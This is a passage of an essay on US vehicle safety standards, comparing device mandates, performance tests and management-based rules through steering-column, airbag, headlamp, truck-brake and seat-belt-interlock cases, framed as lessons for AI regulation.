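# Device mandates and performance tests in vehicle safety law, and what they imply for AI rules

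## Design mandates, performance standards and outcomes

Vehicle safety law in the United States consists largely of numbered federal standards that every new car must meet. Some require carmakers to fit a particular device. Others set a test that the car must pass and let the carmaker decide how to pass it. Both kinds have existed for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the effects of many of them on the road. Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence have similar options. They can require particular safeguards, certain test results, or planning and reporting by developers.

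Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the law behind the vehicle standards, because road deaths were rising. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017), 37,965 people died on US roads in 1956 and 50,894 in 1966. The death rate fell from 6.05 to 5.50 per 100 million miles over that decade, but Americans drove so much more that total deaths rose by a third. Carmakers faced little regulation at the time. The Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association, wrote recommendations, and states borrowed from them for their rules on brakes and headlamps. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that cars were needlessly dangerous. At hearings in 1966, a House committee took evidence of the industry's "chronic subordination of safe design to promotional styling", according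 to Rothberg's *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (1976). The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0.

The Act directed the federal government to issue safety standards for new vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, issues these standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. Each federal motor vehicle safety standard sets a minimum that new vehicles or equipment must meet to be sold, though manufacturers may exceed it. The standards are known by number. Those in the 100s aim to prevent crashes, those in the 200s protect people during a crash, and those in the 300s deal with hazards after a crash, such as leaking fuel.

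### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, no official approves a car before it goes on sale. Instead, the maker certifies on a permanent label that the car meets every applicable standard, a system known as self-certification. The maker need not have run the tests in the standards. NHTSA explained in a letter that makers may base certification on engineering judgment or computer simulation if they take due care, and confirmed in a later notice (2020) that the test procedures govern the agency's own checks.

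Those checks come after the sale. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency's compliance office buys a selection of new cars from dealers each year and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car appears to fail, the maker can examine the car, the instruments and the data. If the failure is confirmed, NHTSA presses for a recall, and a maker that refuses faces a public hearing and a formal decision.

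In the European Union, a public authority must verify that a type of vehicle meets the rules before the maker may sell it. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* contrasts this system, called type approval, with self-certification in the United States. According to the German carmakers' association VDA, approval used to rest mainly on tests of prototypes. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) also requires member states to spot-check vehicles already on the market, so Europe now does some of what NHTSA does. Type approval can stop a bad design before anyone buys it, but makers have to wait for approval of every new model. Self-certification avoids that delay, but when it lets a bad design through, thousands of people may already own the car before the problem is found.

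Self-certification also limits what a US standard can usefully require, because NHTSA must be able to test a car from a dealer's lot in a laboratory and determine, without the manufacturer's help, whether it complies.

### Kinds of rule

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a study of rules for hazardous industries, distinguishes rules that require a means from rules that require an end. The first kind, a design mandate, names the device, material or dimensions a product must have, such as a particular type of valve. The second, a performance standard, requires the product to reach a stated result in a test and lets the maker decide how. The House committee had this second approach in mind in 1966 when it compared vehicle standards to a building code that sets the load a wall must carry and leaves the materials to the builder.

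Many rules are equipment-plus-test rules, which require a type of device and set a test that the device must pass. The National Academies give the example of protective equipment that has to pass tests for fire and impact resistance. A management-based rule requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. Clark and Hadfield explain in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that under such a rule a firm is penalized for failing to produce the plan or failing to follow it.

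The usual argument for performance standards is that they leave room for invention, since a firm that may choose its own method can look for a cheaper one. Official US guidance has long favored them for this reason. A 2011 executive order directed agencies to use them whenever feasible, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. But someone has to be able to measure performance, and Coglianese, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), warns against treating these standards as a panacea.

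Design mandates are easy to verify because an inspector can see whether the part is there, and the firm knows exactly what to do. But no firm may substitute a better part until the rule-maker amends the rule, which can take years. An equipment-plus-test rule stops a maker from fitting a token device that does nothing, though it also writes one type of device into law. The case for management-based rules is strongest where the firm understands the risk better than the regulator and the result is hard to measure. Such rules need inspectors who can tell a serious plan from mere paperwork.

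These categories differ by degree. The scholars Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, quoted in a Mercatus Center paper, describe pure design rules and pure performance rules as the ends of a spectrum. Where a rule falls between them depends largely on what its test measures. A strength test for beams lets a builder use any beam that passes, but it doesn't help a builder who has found a way to do without beams.

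### Test results and outcomes

In 1966, Congress wanted fewer deaths and injuries on the road. A crash test is only a proxy for that outcome. A laboratory runs a car into a barrier at a set speed, and sensors in the dummies take readings that engineers have linked to the risk of injury.

A crash test represents only some of the crashes that happen on the road. In the early 1990s, NHTSA's frontal compliance test ran at 30 mph, which changed the car's velocity by about 33 mph, including the rebound. Hollowell and Hackney, in *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, reported from national crash data that more than 40 percent of deaths and life-threatening injuries in frontal collisions occurred in crashes with a larger velocity change. Passing the test was at best indirect evidence of how a car would perform in those crashes.

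### One hazard under five rules

Until the mid-1960s, American cars had a rigid steering column with a small hub at the driver's end. In a frontal crash, the driver's chest struck the hub, and sometimes the crash also drove the column back towards the driver. Kahane, in *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1981), identified the steering assembly as the most common source of serious injury to drivers in frontal crashes. A government could address this hazard with at least five kinds of rule, which differ in who designs the remedy, who can check it and who bears the consequences if the rule-maker is wrong.

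A safety rule can specify a part. By the 1967 model year, a General Motors division was already supplying General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors with steering columns that collapsed under load, and a rule could have required that column, with its dimensions, in every car. The government would then have chosen the design, and a mechanic could have checked compliance with a ruler. If the government had chosen a poor design, drivers of every make would have suffered more injuries, because no maker could have fitted a better one. Kahane compared the six main energy-absorbing designs that makers went on to use and found them about equally protective and about equally expensive, so a poor choice was unlikely. Requiring one of them by law would have done harm later, once engineers had a better idea than a collapsing column.

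NHTSA's Standard 203, in effect since January 1968, sets a force limit for the steering assembly. A laboratory strikes the assembly with a torso-shaped block at 24 km/h (15 mph), and the force on the block's chest may not exceed 11,120 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car, except for moments totaling no more than 3 milliseconds. J. J. Keller's *Standard No. 203; Impact protection for the driver* (2025) reproduces the text. The manufacturer chooses how to meet the limit, and any laboratory with the right equipment can check the result.

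This rule relied on a guess about the direction of force in a crash. The test block pushes almost straight along the steering column, but crashes on the road often load the column at an angle, which tends to make it bind. Kahane found that the devices compressed by three inches or more in only about half of the crashes in which a driver hit them hard. Drivers in the other half were less protected, even though their cars complied with the law.

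The test was a poor copy of a real crash, but the standards built on it still saved lives. Kahane evaluated Standard 203 together with Standard 204, a companion rule that limits how far a crash may push the column towards the driver, and some voluntary changes to steering wheels. Together, these changes cut a driver's risk of death in a frontal crash by 12 percent, with confidence bounds of 8.5 and 15.5 percent, and added about $10 to the lifetime cost of a car in 1978 dollars. The study compared older cars with newer ones, which can overstate the safety of the newer ones, but Kahane devoted much of it to removing that bias, and most earlier studies found an effect in the same direction.

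Standard 203 also assumed that drivers' chests would keep hitting steering wheels, but an airbag comes between the two. The standard's force limit could have prevented the development of airbags, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 204; Steering Control Rearward Displacement* (2025), a proposal that reviews the history. A performance standard for one component had thus come close to working as a design mandate. In 1979 NHTSA exempted from Standard 203 cars that use something other than seat belts to pass the frontal crash test in Standard 208, its main rule on protecting occupants.

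A whole-vehicle crash test, such as the one in Standard 208, limits the dummies' readings but lets the manufacturer choose how to meet those limits. It can trade off changes to the steering column against an airbag, a belt or a softer front end. Checking compliance costs more, since NHTSA has to wreck a new car each time. If the rule-maker chooses the wrong dummy or crash for the test, the people harmed are those who differ from the dummy or crash in some other way.

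Standard 204 shows when a whole-vehicle test can replace a rule about a part. It allows the top of the steering column to move back no more than 127 mm (5 inches) in a 48 km/h barrier crash. NHTSA proposed dropping this limit for cars with airbags in 1995, but abandoned the proposal in 1998. At that time, Standard 208 let makers substitute a sled test for the crash test. A sled test jolts the occupant compartment without crushing the front of the car, so nothing pushes the column backwards. Makers later lost that option. A computer simulation at George Mason University then found that cars close to failing the 127 mm limit also tended to fail Standard 208's limit on chest compression.

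On that basis, NHTSA issued its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 204; Steering Control Rearward Displacement* (2026), which took effect on July 6, 2026 and exempts vehicles certified to the frontal crash test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported the 1995 proposal but had seen excessive steering wheel movement in small-overlap crashes, where only a corner of the car's front hits something. NHTSA responds that Standard 208 now includes an offset crash test, but some doubt remains because that test engages a wider part of the front than a small-overlap crash does.

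A cap on deaths per mile driven would regulate the outcome directly. No federal vehicle safety standard works this way, but NHTSA regulates fuel economy similarly. It sets an average for a maker's fleet and leaves the weight, engine and shape of each car to the maker. Under a cap on deaths, the maker would decide how to meet the limit and might even try to attract careful drivers, since they would lower its death rate just as better steering columns would.

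Checking whether a car met such a cap would take years. Kahane used five years of national death records to estimate the 12 percent figure to within a few percentage points for passenger cars as a whole, and figures for a single model would be far noisier. The death rate also depends heavily on factors outside the car. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that the number of lives saved by seat belts rose from 800 a year to 6,000 after many states let police ticket people for not wearing them. If the government set the cap too low, it would penalize makers for deaths caused by drunk drivers and bad roads. A cap set too high would allow preventable deaths, which would occur before anyone could calculate the rate.

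A duty to assess and manage the risk would require the maker to study how its steering assemblies injure drivers, write down what it intended to do and then do it. The government would not have to guess which column design would work. To check compliance, NHTSA's staff would have to read the maker's analysis and know enough to find its flaws, because buying a car from a dealer and testing it would not be enough.

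The history of the steering wheel gives mixed support for trusting makers with this work. At about the time Standards 203 and 204 took effect, makers padded the hubs, removed the horn rings and strengthened the rims and spokes, although the tests did not strictly require it. Kahane credited these changes with about a third of the reduction in injuries, but described that kind of attribution as speculative. Some cars went without the improvements. A management duty would require every maker to look for such changes, but how well drivers were protected would still depend on how hard the maker of their car looked.

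## What the Safety Act and the courts let NHTSA require

NHTSA has required particular devices since its first years, starting with seat belts, and the courts have allowed it, although the 1966 Act, read literally, lets the agency set only performance tests. The Act defines a safety standard as a "minimum standard for motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance", in the current wording that NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013) reproduces.

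A Senate committee explained the emphasis on performance in its 1966 report on the bill, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit quoted at length in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1975). The committee contrasted the new standards with those of the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, which were "primarily design specifications". As a buyer, that agency could describe exactly the car it wanted. NHTSA was to regulate how well a part such as the brakes worked, and manufacturers would compete to find better designs.

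Under the Act, every standard must be practicable, meet a need for vehicle safety and use objective terms. Practicability includes the industry's technological ability to reach the standard's goal and the cost of doing so, both of which the House committee wanted NHTSA to consider. To show a safety need, NHTSA must identify a hazard and give evidence that the standard would reduce it. A standard is objective if measurement alone can settle whether a vehicle complies. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, objectivity also protects them from recalls based on tests they could not have reproduced.

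Anyone harmed by a new standard can ask a federal appeals court to strike it down. The judges examine NHTSA's evidence and reasoning but may not replace its policy choices with their own.

### The airbag rule and its dummy

In 1971 NHTSA rewrote Standard 208 to require passive restraints at every seat by August 1975. Passive restraints protect occupants in a crash without any action on their part. The rule set injury criteria, which are limits on the readings from sensors in crash dummies. The dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity, except for very brief peaks, and the load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. The rule did not require airbags, but Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers sued, arguing that only an airbag could meet the criteria and that airbags were not ready for every car.

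In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit found nothing in the record to contradict the first claim, but did not think the claim made the rule unlawful. The court explained in a footnote that NHTSA could set a performance requirement that only one known device could meet, since makers would remain free to develop another device that passed.

The court also accepted technology-forcing rules, which demand a result that current products cannot deliver. Congress had told NHTSA to consider the industry's technological ability, and that instruction would have been pointless if the agency could require only what makers already had. The House committee had rejected an industry proposal to tie the standards to the makers' pace of innovation. NHTSA could therefore force companies to spend more on safety research than they wanted to, though it could not demand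 the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

The carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy. The court held that a test is objective only if it gives identical results under identical conditions, follows a rational procedure and relies on instrument readings instead of human judgment. NHTSA had taken its dummy specification from a Society of Automotive Engineers document that described a research tool in general terms. A dummy could meet that description with a stiff or very flexible neck, which changed the forces on its head, and its chest stiffness could vary too. Two laboratories could therefore crash identical cars, each using a dummy that met the description, and disagree about whether the cars complied.

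NHTSA promised not to hold a failed test against a maker if differences between dummies explained the result. The court called this "illusory", because agency staff would have to judge what had caused the failure. It struck down the dummy specification and ordered NHTSA to postpone the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a better specification. NHTSA could require makers to develop a new safety device, but it could not also make them develop the instrument for testing it. The court also told NHTSA to reconsider how the rule treated convertibles, since a car with a soft top could not pass a rollover test in which the dummies had to stay inside.

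Judge Miller dissented on the dummy, arguing that "objective" meant only "measurable" and that a limit on chest deceleration was measurable even if the dummy still needed work. Miller warned that the ruling would postpone a promising device indefinitely, and saw no reason why an industry that had to develop airbags could not help develop dummies. General Motors had already sent NHTSA suggestions for improving the specification. That supports Miller's point about what the industry could contribute, but it also suggests that NHTSA could have fixed much of the problem before issuing the rule. The majority's concern was practical, since a company that had to certify millions of cars could not tell whether a design complied until it knew which dummy NHTSA would use.

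The remedy for a vaguely specified test dummy was to prescribe its design. NHTSA had noted that it could specify every detail of the dummy in blueprints, because the dummy was a measuring instrument and its performance was not being regulated. Carmakers' freedom to design their own restraints therefore depended on testing them with a dummy whose design was fixed.

### Headlamps of a fixed size

The 1975 case concerned a rule that did specify dimensions. Standard 108 then allowed only round headlamps, either two lamps 7 inches across or four lamps 5¾ inches across. General Motors petitioned NHTSA in late 1972 to allow rectangular lamps. NHTSA agreed, but allowed only one rectangular size, about 6½ by 4 inches, and only on vehicles built between January 1974 and September 1976. Chrysler wanted rectangular lamps but objected to both restrictions. It argued that a fixed size was a design rule,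 which the Act did not authorize.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the rule. It reasoned that if every model had its own lamp, small shops would not stock the less common ones. Drivers would then have trouble replacing a dead headlamp, and many would keep driving at night with one lamp. The court concluded that "uniformity of headlamp size is an element of headlamp performance", though it admitted "room for doubt". It also upheld the time limit as a reasonable trial period, even though Chrysler said it could not retool before the option expired.

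This is a very broad reading of "performance". A rectangular lamp of another size might light the road equally well, but the court counted the chance of finding a spare as performance. Chrysler pointed out that the same argument could justify a standard shape for every part of a car. The court answered that few parts are like headlamps, because most failures are either harmless or alarming enough to make the driver stop. It also warned that its reasoning might not extend to other components. NHTSA nevertheless cited the decision twenty years later to defend a rule about truck brakes.

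### Truck brakes that had to stop in time

Standard 121, for trucks with air brakes, looked much more like the rules the Senate committee had described. It required a truck to stop from a given speed within a set distance, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. NHTSA's first proposal, in 1970, allowed 217 feet to stop from 60 mph, far less than large trucks then needed. Stronger brakes shorten the stop but also lock the wheels more easily, and a tractor-trailer with locked wheels can jackknife.

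Most makers told NHTSA that they could meet both requirements only with an antilock system, in which a small computer on each axle senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake. NHTSA maintained that the standard did not require one. The Ninth Circuit found in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) that the standard did require one, "as a practical matter and beyond doubt".

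Variation in manufacturing made the test stricter than it looked. General Motors reported that the stopping distances of similar trucks could differ by as much as 20 percent. NHTSA adopted a limit of 245 feet in 1971. If a maker's worst truck needed 20 percent more distance to stop than its best, the best had to stop in about 204 feet for the worst to pass. Makers therefore fitted more powerful brakes than the limit seemed to require.

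The antilock systems often failed on the road. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, checked some of its new trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices malfunctioned. General Motors did its own check and found 59 percent not working. Consolidated surveyed trailers again in March 1976 and found faults on 48 percent. These checks covered few vehicles, but other evidence supported them. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some drivers disconnected warning lights that flashed constantly, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock system on its new buses. When the system failed, the driver was left with unusually strong front brakes and nothing to keep the wheels from locking, so a truck that met the standard at the factory could be more dangerous than an older truck.

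NHTSA relaxed the stopping-distance limit several times, reaching 293 feet in 1976. But it admitted in court that it had done no compliance testing in the year after the standard took effect, and it had tested only three complying tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. The Ninth Circuit agreed that trucks needed better brakes but struck down the stopping distances from 60 mph, holding that the standard was neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect. Before NHTSA could enforce a rule that required antilock brakes, it had to show they were reliable in use.

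The court also found that a test could be objective without being practicable. NHTSA defined its test surfaces by skid number, a measure of the friction between tire and road, using 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. Identical surfaces would give identical results, so the test was objective. But the friction of a real track changes with time and wear, so a maker could be sure of passing only if it tested on a slicker surface than the law specified. NHTSA replied that it gave makers a margin by running its own tests on a grippier surface, with a skid number of 85. As in the dummy case, the judges would not accept an informal assurance in place of a written test.

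After the decision, American makers abandoned antilock brakes for heavy vehicles. One supplier, A-C Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 units a year before the decision to about 500 in 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). The court had left companies free to sell the devices, but without the rule, few truck buyers seem to have wanted to pay for a system that had added $1,200 to $1,500 to each vehicle's price and often didn't work.

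### Antilock brakes by name

By 1987 Western Europe had about 1.5 million trucks and tractors with antilock brakes, and the systems had become far more reliable. NHTSA tracked 200 American truck tractors with antilock brakes over two years and recorded 19 failed antilock components. Congress told the agency in 1991 to look at the technology again, and in 1995 NHTSA issued a rule requiring antilock brakes on all heavy vehicles.

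This time NHTSA specified the device. It had considered relying on tests alone, but covering the range of driving conditions would have been expensive. The tests would have needed full and empty trucks, at high and low speeds, on dry concrete, on ice, and with the left wheels on one surface and the right wheels on another. Stopping distances on slippery surfaces also corresponded poorly to the measured friction, so the results would have been hard to repeat. After *Paccar*, a court was unlikely to uphold a test with those faults.

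The rule instead defined an antilock system by what it does. It had to sense how fast the wheels were turning, send that information to a device that worked out a response, and adjust the braking force accordingly. Truck tractors also had to pass one test, a full brake application at 30 mph on a slippery curve. The definition did not require electronics, although every antilock system then on the US market was electronic.

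The definition did exclude several cheaper devices that pulsed the brakes at a fixed rate. NHTSA explained that a system needs to release and reapply the brakes once or twice a second on a very slippery road, but nearly ten times a second on a road with good grip. A device that does not measure wheel speed cannot match its rate to the road. One company that sold brake products replied that the definition described how a system worked, not what it achieved, and sketched a system that would satisfy every clause yet lock all the wheels whenever one locked. NHTSA called the premise "silly", since no manufacturer would build one. NHTSA was probably right about manufacturers, but the example shows that meeting the definition did not guarantee good braking. The curve test gave some protection against bad systems on tractors, and stopping-distance rules issued at the same time gave some on other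 vehicles.

The American Trucking Associations objected that NHTSA had no power to issue a design standard. NHTSA answered that every safety standard affects design, and that design and performance standards differ only in degree. Its rules already required mirrors, windshield wipers and seat belts, and fixed the order of the gear positions on an automatic shift lever. The agency also relied on *State Farm*, the 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court told it to consider requiring airbags specifically.

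William Washington, who had a mechanical alternative to electronic antilock brakes, challenged NHTSA's antilock brake requirement in court without a lawyer. The Tenth Circuit rejected his challenge in *Washington v. Department of Transportation* (1996). It agreed that NHTSA should generally write performance standards, but found the distinction between performance and design "much easier to state in the abstract than to apply". A requirement to stop quickly without locking the wheels may leave a maker with no realistic choice but antilock brakes. If that requirement is lawful, it is hard to see why a court should strike down a rule that explicitly requires antilock brakes. An earlier appeals decision, *Wood v. General Motors*, made the same point with a simpler example, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana in *Perry v. Mercedes Benz of North America, Inc*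 (1991): a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that cars must have lights.

The Tenth Circuit then looked at how NHTSA had written its standards over thirty years. Many were equipment-plus-test rules, which the court found especially common for safety devices such as lamps, head restraints and seat belts. The Act gives NHTSA authority over equipment as well as whole vehicles. Congress had reenacted the relevant provisions in 1994 without objecting to the practice, and had itself ordered a rule of this kind for airbags.

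Finally, the court thought that a rule requiring only a general type of equipment did little to stifle innovation. A manufacturer with a different device that worked at least as well could apply for an exemption while it developed or evaluated the device. It could also petition NHTSA for a new standard that included the device.

Both routes are narrow. The statute limits an exemption for a new safety feature to 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period and to two years, although NHTSA may renew it. The applicant must submit research and testing to show that the feature is at least as safe as the standard requires. Data from a few thousand trucks could show whether a brake system keeps working, but probably not whether it prevents deaths. Because the exemption applies to vehicles, an inventor who does not build trucks needs a truck maker willing to take part.

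General Motors petitioned for a rectangular headlamp and got it about a year later, though only in one size and for a limited time. Washington had already asked NHTSA to evaluate the mechanical brake, and NHTSA had refused. In the 1995 rule, the agency said it had no duty to test every invention people brought to it and could often judge a device by engineering analysis. This is reasonable for an agency with a limited budget, but it means an inventor has to persuade the engineers who wrote the definition.

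### Tight tests and named devices

NHTSA lost at least part of the court challenges to its two rules that set results, for airbags and truck brakes, and fully won the challenges to the two that fixed a lamp's size or named a type of brake. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the challenge in *Washington* was weak; the court said its arguments lacked even rudimentary support. Still, there is reason to expect such results, because a performance standard depends on its test, and a court can strike down the rule if the test dummy is vaguely specified or the road surface is inconsistent. A rule that requires a device can use fewer and simpler tests. Congress asked for performance standards that are also practicable and objective, and when performance is hard to measure, those last two requirements push NHTSA towards naming the device.

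A strict performance test and a rule that names a device can both put the same equipment on every truck, but they treat new designs differently. Under the stopping distances in Standard 121, a maker with a mechanical brake that stopped a truck within the required distance could have certified and sold the truck without asking for approval. Under the 1995 definition, a brake that did not sense wheel speed could not lawfully replace antilock, however well it performed, until NHTSA granted an exemption or changed the rule. Performance tests also had a weakness, because NHTSA warned that a maker could tune a fixed-rate device to do well on one test surface even though it would brake poorly on others.

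## Rules that named a device: headlamps, the seat-belt interlock and the high brake light

The headlamp rule that the Sixth Circuit upheld in 1975 was based on the sealed beam, which American carmakers had adopted for the 1940 model year. Its filament, reflector and lens formed one airtight unit, round and 7 inches across. In older headlamps, dirt and damp dulled the reflector, so the light faded as the car aged. When a sealed beam burned out, the driver replaced the whole unit, which provided a clean reflector and lens as well as a new filament. Every make of car used the same unit, so any garage could stock it.

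State rules soon made the sealed beam almost compulsory, and in the late 1960s NHTSA wrote it into Standard 108. The standard referred makers to detailed drawings by the Society of Automotive Engineers. In 1980 General Motors had to ask whether it could change the shape of a mounting tab. Berndt (1980), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, acknowledged that critics found the standard too specific, but defended fixed dimensions because they made lamps easy to replace, a reason the court had accepted. NHTSA allowed the new tab and told General Motors that a lamp could depart from the drawings as long as it remained interchangeable with others of its size.

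That concession covered tabs but did not let a maker design a different kind of lamp. European carmakers were by then putting replaceable halogen bulbs into headlamps shaped to suit each car, but the American versions of those cars had to use sealed beams. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Pledges To Modernize Headlight Standards Again, For Realsies This Time*, remembers the sealed beams mainly as uglier. They also disrupted the airflow over the front of the car when carmakers were trying to save fuel.

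Meanwhile the case for uniformity was weakening because NHTSA kept approving new sizes. By 1980 a well-stocked garage needed at least two round lamps and two rectangular ones. In 1983, after a petition from Ford, the agency amended Standard 108 to allow headlamps of almost any shape, provided they took a standard replaceable bulb. The 1984 Lincoln Mark VII was the first American car to use them. A driver with a dead headlamp now only had to find the right bulb. NHTSA had kept most of the benefit of uniformity without controlling the lamp's shape, which suggests that the old rule had specified far more than its purpose required.

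Makers who were free to design their own lamps did not always design good ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, began rating headlamps in 2016 by measuring how well they lit the road. It tested more than 80 systems on 31 midsize cars and rated only one good, according to Brumbelow's *Headlights*. For the 2026 model year, 46 percent were rated good. Cars with good visibility ratings have 19 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ratings, and 23 percent fewer night crashes with pedestrians. The institute has an interest in crediting its own ratings, and people who buy cars with good headlamps may differ from other buyers in ways that its statistical controls miss. Still, every badly rated lamp was on a car whose maker had certified it to the federal standard.

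### Adaptive beams

After 1983, Standard 108 still described a headlamp with two beams, an upper and a lower. An adaptive driving beam does not fit that description because its shape keeps changing. A camera detects other vehicles, and software dims only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers, leaving the rest of the road lit as if by high beams. Although the standard limited measured light rather than the dimensions of a part, its limits ruled out such a beam. This performance test had restricted manufacturers to one design, as the force limit on steering assemblies had.

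Drivers had much to gain from the new lamps because most of them don't use their high beams when they could. Brumbelow cites a study in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which only 18 percent of drivers with enough empty road to use high beams had them on. In a 2024 Subaru Solterra, a driver should be able to spot an obstacle in the left lane from 533 feet with high beams but only 202 feet with low beams. Researchers at the institute also found that a car with adaptive beams caused less glare than two cars with ordinary low beams. These findings concern what drivers can see, so they are only indirect evidence of how many crashes the lamps might prevent.

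Toyota petitioned NHTSA to allow adaptive beams in 2013. The agency proposed a rule in October 2018 and issued it in February 2022, nearly nine years after the request, as it recounts in the Federal Register (2024). European drivers had been using the lamps for years. The Tenth Circuit treated the exemption procedure as an outlet for new devices, but NHTSA refused exemption requests from Volkswagen and BMW, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice of denial of petitions for a temporary exemption*.

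The 2022 rule permits adaptive beams without requiring them, and sets track and laboratory tests for them. On the track, the car approaches fixtures fitted with headlamps and taillamps like those on common vehicles, and light meters on the fixtures measure the glare. The laboratory tests check, among other things, that the beam still lights the road well enough, which the track test does not measure.

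Twelve companies and organizations asked NHTSA to change the rule, and in December 2024 it turned them all down. Toyota wanted the option of testing with real vehicles instead of the fixtures, because newer systems can recognize a car by more than its lights. NHTSA answered that every car has lamps, but some electric cars lack other features, such as a grille. Toyota also asked NHTSA to specify how to aim the headlamps on the fixtures, and NHTSA declined, partly because it thought such detail would encourage makers to design narrowly for the test. NHTSA had lost the airbag case because its test dummy was vaguely specified, but this time it could argue that the missing detail would not affect the result, since even a badly aimed headlamp is brighter than the taillamps the system must also detect.

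Makers describe the American test as unusually demanding. Antonio Pantoja of the lamp supplier Hella told Mobility Engineering that Europe approves a headlamp for use on any car, while the United States requires each car model to pass separately. Carlos Montes, who manages lighting at the electric carmaker Rivian and previously worked on adaptive beams at Jaguar Land Rover, said in TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights Europe has had* (2026) that NHTSA wants a measurable pass or fail, while other authorities accept more subjective results. He saw advantages in NHTSA's approach but found it much harder to engineer for. Some of that difficulty comes with self-certification.

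As a result, few American cars have adaptive beams. By fall 2026 about a dozen models from five makers either offered them or were due to. Rivian was fitting them across its range, and Tesla had enabled them on the Models 3, Y, S and X. TechSpot also lists the 2027 Audi Q9, Volvo EX60 and Mercedes-Benz S-Class, and *Audi Just Beat BMW to America With This Headlight Tech* (Boeriu, 2026) adds the 2027 Audi Q7 and SQ7. More cars may have adaptive beams than this list suggests, since Tesla switched the feature on by software update. But Brumbelow says most existing systems still cannot be sold in the United States, according to *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards* (Bomey, 2026).

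NHTSA now agrees that its standard is out of date. In October 2026 it announced that it would rewrite Standard 108 by negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee of up to 18 outside members helps draft the rule. The agency had not used that procedure for lighting in more than 25 years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* lists among the subjects glare, LEDs, the height and aim of headlamps, and closer alignment with foreign rules.

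### The seat-belt interlock

The sealed-beam rule lasted for decades because drivers had no reason to object to it, but they objected to the interlock immediately. In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts. In cars from before the 1972 model year, about one occupant in five used an available lap belt and one in twenty an available shoulder belt. The passive restraint requirement was repeatedly delayed, so NHTSA looked for an interim measure.

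Standard 208 required cars built after August 15, 1973 to have either airbags or another passive restraint, or seat belts with an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes the interlock requirement as covering only cars without passive restraints. The interlock was legally optional, but few makers had airbags ready to sell, and almost every 1974 model came with an interlock.

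NHTSA had designed the interlock to defeat known tricks. Cars of the previous two model years had a light and a buzzer, which owners silenced by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it. The 1974 system therefore checked the order of events. The starter motor would turn only if the belt was pulled out or buckled after a sensor in the seat had detected the occupant.

NHTSA had done little to find out how drivers would react to the interlock. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) could find only one NHTSA study that tried the device before the rule, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about half of trips in cars with a buzzer and light, and 56 percent in cars with an interlock, but the difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each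 group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Rental customers had little reason to tamper with a car they would return in a few days. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had already studied privately owned cars and found that the buzzer made no detectable difference to belt use.

On the road, the interlock at first did better than the trial had suggested. For *Safety Belt Interlock System*, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) sent observers to watch traffic in 19 cities and checked license plates to confirm each car's age. In February 1974, 64 percent of front-seat occupants in 1974 models were wearing both lap and shoulder belts. By November the figure had dropped to 41 percent. In 1973 models it stayed between 3 and 6 percent all year.

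The interlock accounted for only part of that gap. The 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt, so anyone who put on the lap belt normally wore the shoulder belt too, while people in older cars could leave the shoulder belt off. A fairer comparison counts everyone who wore at least a lap belt, which at the end of 1974 was 51 percent of people in 1974 cars and 28 percent in 1973 cars. Together, the interlock and the new belt had still nearly doubled belt use, even after owners had spent months learning to bypass the system.

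The interlock was easy to get around. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 owners and drivers of 1974 cars by telephone, and a third said that someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 percent left the system working but bypassed it by buckling the belt behind their backs, hooking it to the door handle, or starting the engine without sitting down. Many found the belts uncomfortable or thought them unnecessary on short trips. Only 31 percent called the shoulder belt comfortable, and Chrysler owners complained of belts that locked or came up short when pulled out.

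Interlock malfunctions gave some owners a better reason to object. Nineteen percent reported one, most often that the car would not start after they had buckled up, and about half of those owners were still driving with the fault. Of all those interviewed, 59 percent had an unfavorable impression of the system and 36 percent a favorable one. Even among people who said they usually wore both belts, 41 percent disliked it.

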